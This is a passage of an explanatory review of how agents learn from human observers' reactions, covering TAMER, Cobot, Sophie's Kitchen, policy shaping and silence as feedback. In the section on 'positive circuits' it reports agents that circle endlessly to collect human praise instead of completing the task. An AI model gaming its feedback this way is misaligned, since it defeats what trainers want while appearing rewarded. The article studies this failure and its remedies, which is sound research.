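# Learning from a human observer's reactions to an agent's actions

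## What it means to learn from an observer's reactions

When a machine learns from an observer's reactions, a person watches what it does and responds, and the machine changes its later behaviour based on that response. The machine, which researchers call the agent, may be a robot, a program or a language model. The person watching is the observer, whether or not she means to teach. Her reaction can be a button press, a word, a frown, a hand put out to stop a robot's arm, or silence. *Robot Learning from Feedback*, a short reference article by Broekens, defines feedback as a signal from a human observer about how appropriate a particular behaviour was in a particular place and time.

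The method is of interest because it is hard for a programmer to write down in advance what counts as good behaviour in someone's home. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, defining a valid scoring rule is as hard as solving the problem itself. But the people who live in the home usually know good behaviour when they see it, and their reactions often reveal that judgement.

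Suppose a home robot is clearing a table. It picks up a half-full glass of tea and carries it towards the sink, and the person on the sofa looks up and frowns. A human guest would probably guess that she had not finished her tea. The robot has an image of a face with lowered brows and a log of its own movements, but no record of what she wanted. She may have wanted the tea, disliked the way the gripper held the glass by its rim, or just read an unwelcome message on her phone.

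### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most work on the subject borrows its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. A reward function R(s, a) scores each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes this function and the agent receives its scores as it acts. In the tea example, the reward function expresses what the person on the sofa wants, and the agent never sees it directly.

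Actions have consequences later on, so agents aim at the return, which is the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose clearing the glass earns a reward of 1 for a tidier table and then −5 one step later, when the person reaches for her tea. With γ at 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5.

The advantage of an action is how much its return exceeds the average return of the agent's current policy in the same situation. If clearing the glass has a return of −3.5 and leaving it has a return of 0, a robot that clears such glasses half the time averages −1.75. Clearing therefore has an advantage of −1.75, and leaving has an advantage of +1.75. These advantages change as the robot learns, because its policy changes.

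Credit assignment means deciding which of the agent's earlier actions a reaction is about. If a robot reached, gripped, lifted and turned in the two seconds before a person frowned, the frown could be about any of those actions. A prompt reaction leaves far fewer possibilities, but only if the agent acts slowly enough. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, judged from experience and studies of reaction times that a person has time to label a specific action when actions are several seconds apart, but not when the agent takes several actions per second.

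### Six steps from behaviour to lesson

Between the robot's movement and anything it learns there are six steps, and something can go wrong at each.

1. The agent acts. The robot takes the glass. A reaction can only concern behaviour that occurred, so a robot that never leaves a glass standing gets no reaction to leaving one. Accidents mislead too: if the gripper slips, the observer frowns at a spill that the policy never chose.
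2. The observer perceives the act, or part of it. She may have looked up when the glass was already at the sink, and someone who missed the start can frown at a thing the robot did not do.
3. The observer interprets what she saw. She might take the robot to be tidying, fetching a refill or malfunctioning, and her reaction concerns the act as she understood it.
4. The observer evaluates. She sets the act against what she wants, which may differ between Monday and Friday. She may also go by the result and blame a sensible act that turned out badly.
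5. The observer expresses her evaluation, or fails to. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) reports smiles and nods after a robot's correct behaviour, and frowns and averted gaze after its errors. It also reports that some participants showed much more than others, and that some reactions blurred the line between positive and negative.
6. The agent decodes the reaction. Its sensors have to catch the reaction, and a decoder, which is a fixed or learned rule, has to turn it into an evaluation of the agent's behaviour.

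Sensing can fail for mundane reasons. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used neck-worn cameras to record people's faces while they watched videos of human and robot errors. They excluded five of their 30 participants for technical problems or poor data, and in two cases large earrings had shaken and disturbed the image. Even a clean recording can be hard to interpret. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note that a smile can come from satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. A reaction may also follow an event after a variable delay, or come before it, in anticipation.

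Metz and colleagues write decoding as a function φ that takes a raw measurement m and returns a pair, φ(m) = (target, value). The agent needs both. Given a value of −1 with no target, a robot can't tell whether to change its grip, its timing or its choice of glass. Broekens adds that people who teach robots mix evaluations of what the robot has done with encouragement about what it is about to do and attempts to direct its attention. A decoder that mistakes encouragement for praise of the previous action will strengthen the wrong behaviour.

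Better cameras and decoders improve only the last step, inferring the observer's opinion from her reaction. If she misunderstood what the robot was doing, even a perfect decoder will recover her opinion of what she thought it was doing.

### Reactions, demonstrations and comparisons

People can also teach machines through demonstrations and advice. In a demonstration, the robot learns from a person performing the task, for instance by recording while she steers it around the table. The robot is shown the right behaviour, whereas it can learn from a frown at most that something was wrong. But the demonstrator must be able to do the task. Knox and Stone give the example of piloting a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert, although a layperson may well be able to judge the flight. Similarly, they point out that a trainer sometimes knows that the agent did badly without knowing why, and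 can then judge its behaviour but not tell it what to do instead.

An agent can learn from a person's comparisons of recorded behaviour. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a system that periodically showed a person two clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which came closer to the goal. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 judgements, and the person had to review only around 0.1% of the agent's behaviour. Each answer is tied to two specific clips, which removes much of the credit-assignment problem but also some of the context. For example, a stranger who compares a clip of a glass being carried off with a clip of a glass left alone cannot know whether the owner was still thirsty.

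How much each kind of feedback can reveal about a reward can partly be worked out mathematically. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats rewards as weighted sums of features and analyses which weights remain possible after feedback. Demonstrations constrain only behaviours that begin in the same situation, while comparisons can rank any two behaviours, so comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward. They also leave less ambiguity than corrections, in which a person amends what the robot did. This result concerns the feedback each method could supply in principle, so it does not establish which method makes the best use of a person's time. Designers can also combine methods. *MAVRL* (2026) learns a single reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals.

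### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a reaction the observer gives to influence the agent, such as saying "leave that" or pressing a thumbs-down button. Implicit feedback also carries information about the agent's performance, but the observer doesn't give it to influence the agent. The frown over the tea is probably implicit. If the observer notices that the robot responds to frowns, and next time deliberately frowns harder towards the camera, that frown is explicit feedback.

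Researchers differ on whether a person's purpose determines if a signal is implicit. Metz and colleagues class gestures and spoken language as implicit even when the person means them for the agent, because a system needs a statistical model to interpret them, and they record intention separately. Cui and colleagues reserve "implicit" for signals that people don't intend as communication. Purpose is the more useful test here, since only an observer who is teaching has reason to adjust her reactions to the learner.

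The case for implicit feedback is that people react anyway, by frowning for example, so giving it takes no extra effort. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) argues that button presses and comparison labels demand mental effort and interrupt whatever the person was doing. However, Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to be less informative over a given stretch of time, and perhaps harder to interpret.

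Silence is hard to place in either category, because an observer who does not object may be content or may not be watching. Metz and colleagues note that a system can treat the absence of feedback as tacit agreement. They also suggest that a rating someone volunteers probably reflects a stronger opinion, good or bad, than one given on request.

### What one frown is worth

Probability theory gives a way to say how much the robot should learn from a reaction. Let the robot consider two hypotheses about the person: she wants the glass left alone, or she does not mind. Before it acts it has no reason to favour either, so each gets a probability of 0.5. Suppose that a person who wants the glass left alone frowns with probability 0.6 when the robot takes it, and that a person who does not mind frowns with probability 0.1, for some unrelated reason. The numbers are invented, but the rule for combining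 them, Bayes' theorem, is general:

P(wants it left alone | frown) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86

Suppose there are 100 living rooms. In 50 of them the person wants the tea, and 30 of those people frown. In the other 50 nobody minds, but five people frown anyway. So 30 of the 35 people who frown want the glass left alone.

In this example, the absence of a frown is also evidence, though weaker than a frown. Twenty of the people who wanted their tea did not frown, compared with 45 of those who did not mind, so when the person does not frown, the probability that they wanted the glass left alone falls from 0.5 to 20/65, or about 0.31.

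How far the robot's belief moves depends on the two figures 0.6 and 0.1. They make up a small observer model, which is the agent's set of assumptions about how a person's wishes, beliefs and attention produce reactions. If this person frowns at everything, so that the second figure is also 0.6, the robot's belief stays at 0.5. If the second figure is 0.3, the belief rises only to 0.67. A second frown on another evening would take the robot from 0.86 to 0.97, provided the two frowns were independent evidence. If one long headache caused both, the robot would become very confident without good reason.

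### From clickers to Cobot

Animal trainers used such signals long before roboticists did. In clicker training, the trainer makes a short click immediately after the animal does something desirable, then gives it food. *Function matters*, a review of research on the technique, traces its popular form to a 1951 article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A magazine journalist then challenged him to prove the method on a pet dog, and in 20 minutes he taught a Dalmatian to jump up a wall, using a camera flash instead of a click. Researchers still disagree about what the click does. It might mark the act in the animal's memory, bridge the delay until the food arrives, or become rewarding in itself through association with food. By the review's count, four of five controlled studies found that animals did not learn faster with it. Roboticists nevertheless adopted the technique. *Shaping robot behavior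 using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that learned several tasks through strategically timed reinforcement, and *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters* (Yoon, Burke and colleagues, 2000) applies clicker training to an animated creature.

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program that learned from the reactions of many people outside the laboratory. It ran in LambdaMOO, an online world made entirely of text, where people talked and acted by typing verbs. Every few minutes, Cobot chose among nine actions, such as starting a topic, introducing two users to each other or staying silent. Anyone present could type "reward" or "punish". Cobot also counted verbs that users already exchanged among themselves, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker signals, which the researchers called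 implicit. It attributed every signal to the last action it had chosen. This was sometimes wrong, because Cobot also answered questions, and users who rewarded an answer unknowingly rewarded whatever it had last done on its own initiative.

Over five months Cobot took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users, about one event for every twenty actions. Most users lost interest quickly, and 218 of them gave 20 events or fewer. For most users the learned policy stayed close to random choice. One enthusiast gave 594 events, and the policy Cobot learned for that user chose "roll calls", a local word game, with probability 0.99. The average reward Cobot received fell over the period, which on its own could be mistaken for a sign that the program was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues attributed the fall to changing tastes and to a habit they saw in two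 of the most dedicated trainers, who gave less feedback of either kind as Cobot came to behave as they wished.

### Five views of the frown

Researchers have since built agents on quite different assumptions about what a reaction is.

- A reaction is a reward to be predicted: the frown is a low score, and the agent learns which actions will earn high ones, as in Knox and Stone's TAMER framework.
- A reaction is a comment on the agent's current behaviour: the frown means that taking the glass was worse than what the robot usually does, which makes it a report of advantage.
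- A reaction is a cooperative partner's deliberate choice: the observer could have smiled, spoken or done nothing, and the agent asks what she must want if frowning was the sensible option.
- A reaction is an unintended symptom of approval or disapproval: the frown escapes the observer whether or not she cares to teach, and the agent needs a decoder that links faces to how well things are going.
- A reaction is a signal whose meaning the agent must itself learn: the robot starts without knowing what this person's frown stands for, and has to work that out along with what she wants.

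## The reaction as a reward to be predicted

The simplest of the five views treats a reaction as a score. A person who watches a robot knows what she wants and can usually see where an action is leading, so her approval or disapproval already takes the consequences into account. In the tea example, a robot that learns only from rewards has to receive the −5 for the missing tea and then work out that taking the glass led to it. An observer who frowns as the gripper closes has already foreseen the missing tea, so the robot only needs to learn what reaction each action gets and choose the action with the best predicted reaction.

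Knox and Stone turned this idea into a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). They argue that an attentive trainer makes the agent's problem much easier. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward may result from something the agent did long before, so the agent has to consider its whole history when assigning credit. If a trainer responds promptly to an action or a short run of actions, the agent only has to consider its recent behaviour. It can then treat the trainer's signal as a label on that behaviour and use supervised learning, or learning from labelled examples, which is generally easier than reinforcement learning and has better-developed tools.

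### How TAMER works

TAMER models the trainer's signals as following a hidden function H(s, a), which gives her reaction to action *a* in situation *s*. The agent builds an estimate of this function, Ĥ. The estimate doesn't have to match the size of her reactions. If it ranks the actions in each situation as she would, the agent will behave just as it would with H itself.

At every time step the agent runs through the same loop:

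1. It collects any signal *h* that the trainer has sent since the previous step. In the original experiments she pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval.
2. If there is a signal, the agent subtracts its own prediction from *h* and moves the prediction a small part of the way towards the signal. If there is none, it leaves the model alone, since a silent trainer may be satisfied, distracted or gone.
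3. It observes the new situation and predicts the reaction to each available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the tea robot predicts a reaction of 0.2 to taking the glass and 0.1 to waiting. It takes the glass, and the trainer sends −1. The error is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. If the robot corrects a tenth of the error, its prediction for taking the glass falls to 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08. Waiting now has the higher prediction, so the robot will wait next time. An agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction can therefore still try new ones, because the trainer's disapproval lowers that prediction until another action's is higher. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their tasks, but they note that it fails for a good action that the trainer has never thought of.

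The agent maximises only the next reaction, which corresponds to a discount factor γ of 0, so the loop involves no planning.

When an agent acts fast, TAMER spreads each signal over several recent actions according to how long people usually take to react. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the delay, and each past step gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that the signal was about that step. In one experiment the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody reacts so fast. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The agent then combines the features of these steps in the same proportions, predicts a reaction to the mixture and corrects the error as before. The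 calculation assumes that each signal concerns a single action. Knox and Stone concede that this is sometimes wrong, but expect little harm because the credit is spread out anyway.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two computer tasks. In Tetris, each action was the final placement of a falling piece, and the agent took less than one action per second, so trainers could judge each placement separately. Nine people trained agents, each after two practice runs. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm that the researchers ran reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games, and the best comparable published method reached 50 after 120 games.

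Other programs played far better in the end. One that searched directly for good playing rules cleared 586,103 lines per game, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing in the first 500. TAMER's agents stopped improving early, partly because most trainers gave no more feedback after the fifth game. These trainers said they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. The comparison also counts only the agent's games, not the trainers' practice.

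In Mountain Car, a test of fast action, a simulated car sits between two hills and has to rock back and forth until it has the momentum to reach the top of one. Nineteen people trained TAMER agents for three runs of 20 attempts, with the first run counted as practice. The comparison was with two versions of a reinforcement learning algorithm known to do well on this task, one tuned for the best total over three attempts and the other for the best total over 20. TAMER's agents consistently beat the first version. They beat the second for five attempts, after which the two performed about equally. Results depended heavily on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers outperformed both versions, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the second. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

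These results are good evidence that ordinary people can teach an agent quickly without writing a reward function, but they give no reason to expect that an agent taught this way will end up performing best. Knox and Stone suggested relying on people early in training, then using the task's own score, where there is one, to refine what the agent has learned. They pursued this combination in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010).

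### Deep TAMER

The first TAMER agents predicted reactions from weighted sums of features that a programmer had chosen. A home robot with a camera has no ready-made list of features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network and used it to train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from the screen image.

With only perhaps a thousand signals from a trainer in a session, it is difficult to train a network that reads images, which has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers. Warnell and colleagues set most of these before the trainer arrived. They recorded screens from random play and trained part of the network to compress two successive screens, 51,200 pixels in all, into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct them. This part stayed fixed during teaching, so the agent had to learn only a small network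 that turned the 100 numbers into a predicted reaction for each of the game's four actions. The agent also stored every signal and trained repeatedly on the stored signals, once every ten time steps, whereas new ones came about once every 25.

Warnell and colleagues assumed a reaction delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds. At roughly 20 time steps per second, one press of the approval key therefore raised the predictions for about 76 steps. Most of those steps had little to do with what the trainer liked, and only further signals could separate them from the relevant ones.

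Nine people each played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents played better than their trainers after seven minutes and better than a professional game tester by the end. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their trainer. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Two deep reinforcement learning methods also learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes, and in published results they still fail at this game after 50 to 100 million steps.

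An agent can surpass its teacher, which supports the claim that people can judge behaviour they could not produce themselves. But the evidence comes from one game, Bowling, which favours this method. The score arrives long after the decisions that earn it, which hampers ordinary reinforcement learning, while a spectator can easily see whether the ball is heading for the pins. The 15 minutes also do not include the advance training on recorded screens.

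### Why an agent can profit from going in circles

When an agent's reward comes from human feedback, setting the discount factor γ to 0.9 or higher can ruin its behaviour, because people praise more than they punish. Programmers who write their own reward functions rarely set γ lower than that, because an agent that weighs future rewards can find routes to a goal that nobody showed it. An agent that looks only one reaction ahead might miss those routes.

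Knox and Stone added up the feedback of 46 trainers from earlier experiments with Tetris and Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers mostly praised their agents even though the agents could not clear ten lines a game.

Suppose a robot is learning to reach a door and can circle a nearby pillar in four steps. Three of the steps look like progress, so the trainer rewards each with +1. The fourth leads away from the door and earns −1. Each lap therefore earns +2, and the robot can repeat it forever. Going through the door earns +1 once and ends the exercise. A robot that adds up all future reward will keep circling the pillar, even though the trainer penalizes the step away from the door.

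Praising the robot more at the door helps only if the robot discounts the future heavily. The table gives the value of circling forever. The reward at the door would have to exceed this value to get the robot through.

| Discount factor γ | Value of circling for ever |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 5.76 |
| 0.99 | 50.75 |
| 1 | no limit |

At γ = 0 the two options tie, so slightly stronger praise at the door is enough to decide between them. At γ = 0.99 the trainer would have to press the approval key more than 50 times to do the same.

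Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) and looked for it in real feedback. They trained a reinforcement learning agent to maximise each of the 19 models of human reward from the Mountain Car experiment, at a range of discount factors. All 19 models led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. These agents collected more predicted human reward than agents that did the task well. The researchers watched five of the failures, and in all five the car was going round in circles. Many agents did well at first and failed only after further learning.

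The trainers in that experiment had taught agents that considered only the next reaction, and they might have taught a far-sighted agent differently. Knox and Stone therefore ran another experiment, in which people recruited online taught a simulated robot to navigate a 30-cell maze. Each of the 42 trainers taught an agent with one of five discount factors, and agents with higher factors again succeeded less often. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could easily have been. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's feedback created at least one loop that the agent could repeat for a net positive reward.

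Some trainers did adapt their feedback to how the agent used it. With γ at 0.99 or above, most gave more punishment than reward, and one person training a γ = 0.9 agent reported that only the punishment key worked. This fits poorly with a method that tries to predict feedback from the situation and the action alone.

### The short-horizon reply and its price

The remedy suggested by TAMER is to keep γ at or near 0. If the trainer has already considered an action's consequences, adding up her future reactions counts those consequences twice. Knox and Stone found that earlier designers had also tended toward lower values of γ, without remarking on it. Cobot, the program that learned from users of an online world, had a γ of 0.7. One apparent exception used 0.99, but its time steps were only 5 milliseconds, so reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value.

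An agent with γ = 0 learns what to do in each place but nothing about why, so the trainer has to supervise every step. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) therefore tests another remedy, a maze in which reaching the goal returns the robot to the start without ending the task. In the door example, circling the pillar averages 0.5 per step. A route on which the trainer praises every step averages 1, and the robot can now repeat that route after going through the door. Praise that is too generous by the same amount at every step no longer changes which behaviour is best.

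With 107 trainers, agents at every discount factor below 1 now did about equally well, and those at γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. The far-sighted agents had also learned something about the goal. When the researchers blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents at γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

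This success depended on the maze being small. The agent could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which no robot could do for every situation in a house. When Knox and Stone switched the agent to a planning method that concentrates on nearby situations, as is common for large problems, the average time to the first success rose from 93 steps to 272. They suspect that praise was again the cause. Visited cells had gained positive values while unvisited ones were still at zero, so the agent kept returning to where it had been. For large tasks, considering only the next reaction remained the safer choice.

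### What people tried to say in Sophie's Kitchen

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, cast doubt on the idea that people use a reward signal only to reward. It appeared in 2006, three years before the main TAMER experiments. The researchers built a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a virtual robot, Sophie, learns to bake a cake. Sophie can move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and can pick up, put down and use flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The game has about 10,000 situations, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt. Sophie learned by ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 0.75.

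Eighteen people taught her for $5 to $10 each, depending on how much of the cake she could then bake alone. They gave feedback on a scale from −1 to 1 by dragging the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one. They could click on an object first to mark the message as being about it. The algorithm ignored this mark, which was only there to show the researchers what people had in mind. All but one participant successfully taught the task.

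The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people used them to tell Sophie what to do next. For eight participants, fewer than half of the object messages concerned the object she had last used. The clearest evidence came when Sophie faced the shelf and people rewarded the empty bowl or tray sitting on it. Leaving the object there was no achievement, so the reward could only mean that she should pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants gave rewards of this kind. An agent that treats every signal as feedback on past actions would credit such a reward to whatever it had just done. Adjusting for reaction time cannot correct this, because the action the person has in mind has not happened yet.

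On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing badly, so her improvement does not explain this. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage her, and several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. They also suggest that people may have given up on punishment because it had no visible effect. The study's results cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to a designer because an agent that visibly responds to disapproval would receive more of it under the second explanation, but not necessarily under the first.

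The participants also changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the learner worked. The researchers had expected feedback to decline, but rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Several participants said they had realized their feedback was working, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. Many also tried the object messages early on, noticed they made no difference and stopped using them. Knox and Stone similarly expected trainers to raise their standards as an agent improves, so they recommended models that give more weight to recent feedback. Such a model can follow a slow change in standards, but it cannot tell whether a particular message is praise, encouragement or an instruction.

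### Where the view stands now

TAMER and Sophie's Kitchen are early examples of this research, but designers still use the central step of fitting a model to people's judgements and letting the agent act on its predictions. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, sorted methods from the previous decade's papers into four families, one of which works through the reward. The system behind the simulated backflip also predicts human judgements, but then maximises the predicted reward over many steps in a simulator. *MAVRL* (2026) uses ratings as one of several sources of evidence about an underlying reward.

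Designers have also looked for signals that require less effort from the trainer than pressing a button, and some later versions of TAMER use her facial expressions instead.

The method has held up better than the word "reward" as a name for human feedback. Knox and Stone remarked in 2012 that if γ = 0 turned out to be ideal for human feedback, researchers might need another name for it, because a signal that already accounts for the future is not a reward in the reinforcement learning sense. COACH, a later algorithm, interprets the feedback as a measure of how an action compares with what the agent usually does.

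## The reaction as a comment on the agent's current behaviour

A two-year-old uses the toilet for the first time, and his parents give him a sweet. He could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it must be the right thing to do, since his parents rewarded it. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to distinguish two ways of teaching. When the sweet is an incentive, a child who wants as many sweets as possible may find ways to earn them that his parents never intended, but when it is a message, he has no reason to collect more once he has understood it.

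Researchers who treat an observer's reactions as messages take a frown to mean roughly "that was wrong", but they disagree about what the observer compares the action with. If she compares it with the correct action, the robot should get the same frown for taking the glass on its first day and on its hundredth. If she compares it with what the robot usually does, her reaction to the same action will change as the robot improves.

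### Payment or message

Psychologists have often assumed that rewards and punishments from other people work through the same learning mechanisms as any other good or bad outcome, as *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) notes. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested what people expect when they teach, using the positive loops that had trapped Knox and Stone's reward-maximising agents. These loops do no harm to a learner that takes each reward to mean "this step was right". Teachers should therefore avoid creating loops if they expect the learner to maximise reward, but have no need to if they expect it to treat rewards as comments on its actions.

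The 2019 paper reports the full series of experiments. In the first, 39 participants, recruited online, trained virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the flowerbeds. The garden had nine tiles. Each of the 24 trials showed a different dog taking a single step, and together the trials covered every possible step. Participants responded using a slider marked with a mild shock, a scolding, nothing, praise and treats, and the researchers scored the responses from −1 to 1.

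One possible loop took a dog three steps up the path, two steps through the flowerbeds and one step back to the start. The feedback for these six steps added up to +1.20 on average, so a dog would have earned the equivalent of more than a handful of treats on each lap without ever reaching the house. Participants also said which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. In a count that used these answers, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would want to repeat.

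Ho and colleagues tested whether people use a physical reward, such as a biscuit, more like a payment and praise more like a message. They gave 40 people a slider with only physical rewards and punishments, and another 40 a slider with only praise and scolding. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

These experiments did not show whether teachers would remove the loops if they saw a dog progress. In two further experiments, participants taught a single dog that improved on a preset schedule. After two days of perfect performance, the six-step loop still earned +0.67. In the longer experiment, after seven perfect days, it earned +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Rewards for correct steps had fallen by then but were still clearly positive. In a third set of experiments, people taught real learning algorithms, some of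 which maximised reward while others inferred the behaviour the teacher wanted. Across all three sets, Ho and colleagues found that people were strongly biased towards using rewards and punishments to communicate.

People seem to expect punishment to communicate too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

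### Policy shaping: counting right and wrong

If a reaction is a message about the right action, an agent can treat each one as evidence and combine them with Bayes' theorem. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, built such a method for an observer who labels actions "right" or "wrong". They call the reliability of these labels their consistency, C, which is the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. Let *d* be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals that one action has received in one situation. If the agent starts with no opinion, then:

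P(action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

Suppose C is 0.8. One approval gives a probability of 0.8, and three approvals give 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.98. Only the difference between the number of approvals and disapprovals counts, so ten approvals and seven disapprovals also give 0.98, even though that much disagreement is a reason to doubt that C is 0.8. With C at 0.55, three approvals give only 0.65. With C at 0.5, the labels carry no information, and the probability stays at 0.5.

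Griffith and colleagues assume that the observer has one best action in mind for each situation, so approval of one action also counts against the others. The agent multiplies the resulting probabilities by those it has learned from the task's own score, then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the score gives probabilities of 0.7 for taking a glass and 0.3 for leaving it, while the observer's labels give 0.2 and 0.8. The products are 0.14 for taking and 0.24 for leaving, so the robot leaves the glass with a probability of 0.63. The observer's influence grows as she gives more evidence, and a designer doesn't have to decide how many points a "right" is worth.

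A NeurIPS reviewer objected that counting labels turns them into values. The count is a number, but the agent uses it differently from a reward. A hundredth approval barely changes a probability that is already close to 1, and the agent has no incentive to seek more approvals.

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger, and compared it with three methods that turn labels into rewards. They scored each agent on a scale where 0 meant no improvement over learning without feedback and 1 meant the highest possible score. With perfect labels after every action, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for the best alternative. When only half the actions were labelled and 80% of the labels were correct, policy shaping was still ahead in Frogger (0.22 to 0.09) but behind in Pac-Man (0.13 to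 0.25). In a larger version of Frogger, policy shaping still helped, while the other methods had almost no effect because their settings no longer suited the size of the game.

The "observer" in all these tests was a program that looked up the best action and sometimes gave the wrong label. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes the lack of human users and calls for experiments with them. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz did test the method with people and a real robot, with C set at 0.9, in a study of how a robot should behave when nobody is watching, *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*.

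### What silence can mean

An agent using this form of policy shaping learns nothing from silence. In a technical report, Loftin, Roberts and colleagues (2014) observe that some trainers convey their judgement by saying nothing. Some trainers only praise good actions, while others only scold bad ones. The agent can interpret silence correctly only if it knows which kind of trainer it has.

The model therefore includes the trainer's strategy, meaning how often she gives explicit praise after a correct action and explicit punishment after an incorrect one. The invented figures below illustrate this, assuming that the robot assigns equal probability to an action being right or wrong and that trainers never praise or punish by mistake.

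| Trainer | Praises a right action | Punishes a wrong action | P(right), given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 80% | 10% | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.18 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50 |
| Mostly punishes | 10% | 80% | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.82 |

The first trainer is silent after 90% of wrong actions and the third after 90% of right ones, so silence from the first indicates a wrong action and silence from the third a right one. An agent that ignores silence treats every trainer as the balanced one, and loses most of the information the other two provide.

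In user studies, Loftin and colleagues found that people did use a variety of strategies. Their two algorithms learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as numbers. The task was a contextual bandit, in which choices don't affect later situations, so the result does not show that the algorithms would work for a robot whose mistakes take several steps to become visible.

The same calculation can mislead the robot. If the mostly punishing trainer is silent after the same action three times, the robot's estimated probability that the action is right rises from 0.5 to 0.99, even if she is silent only because she has left the room. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) mentions later work by Cederborg and colleagues on interpreting silence within policy shaping.

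### The same action, praised and then punished

Policy shaping and Loftin's algorithms both assume that the observer judges an action the same way however well the agent behaves overall. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues doubted this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, but tiredness could explain that just as well. The researchers therefore looked for a case in which people would praise an action from one learner and punish the same action from another.

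They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as quickly as possible without crossing certain cells. The dog behaved in one of three ways. A bad dog walked straight through the forbidden cells, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant watched two rounds of one kind of behaviour. In the third round every dog did the alright thing, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared reactions to the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50:

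| First two rounds | Third round | Mean reaction | Median reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright (improving) | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Alright (steady) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
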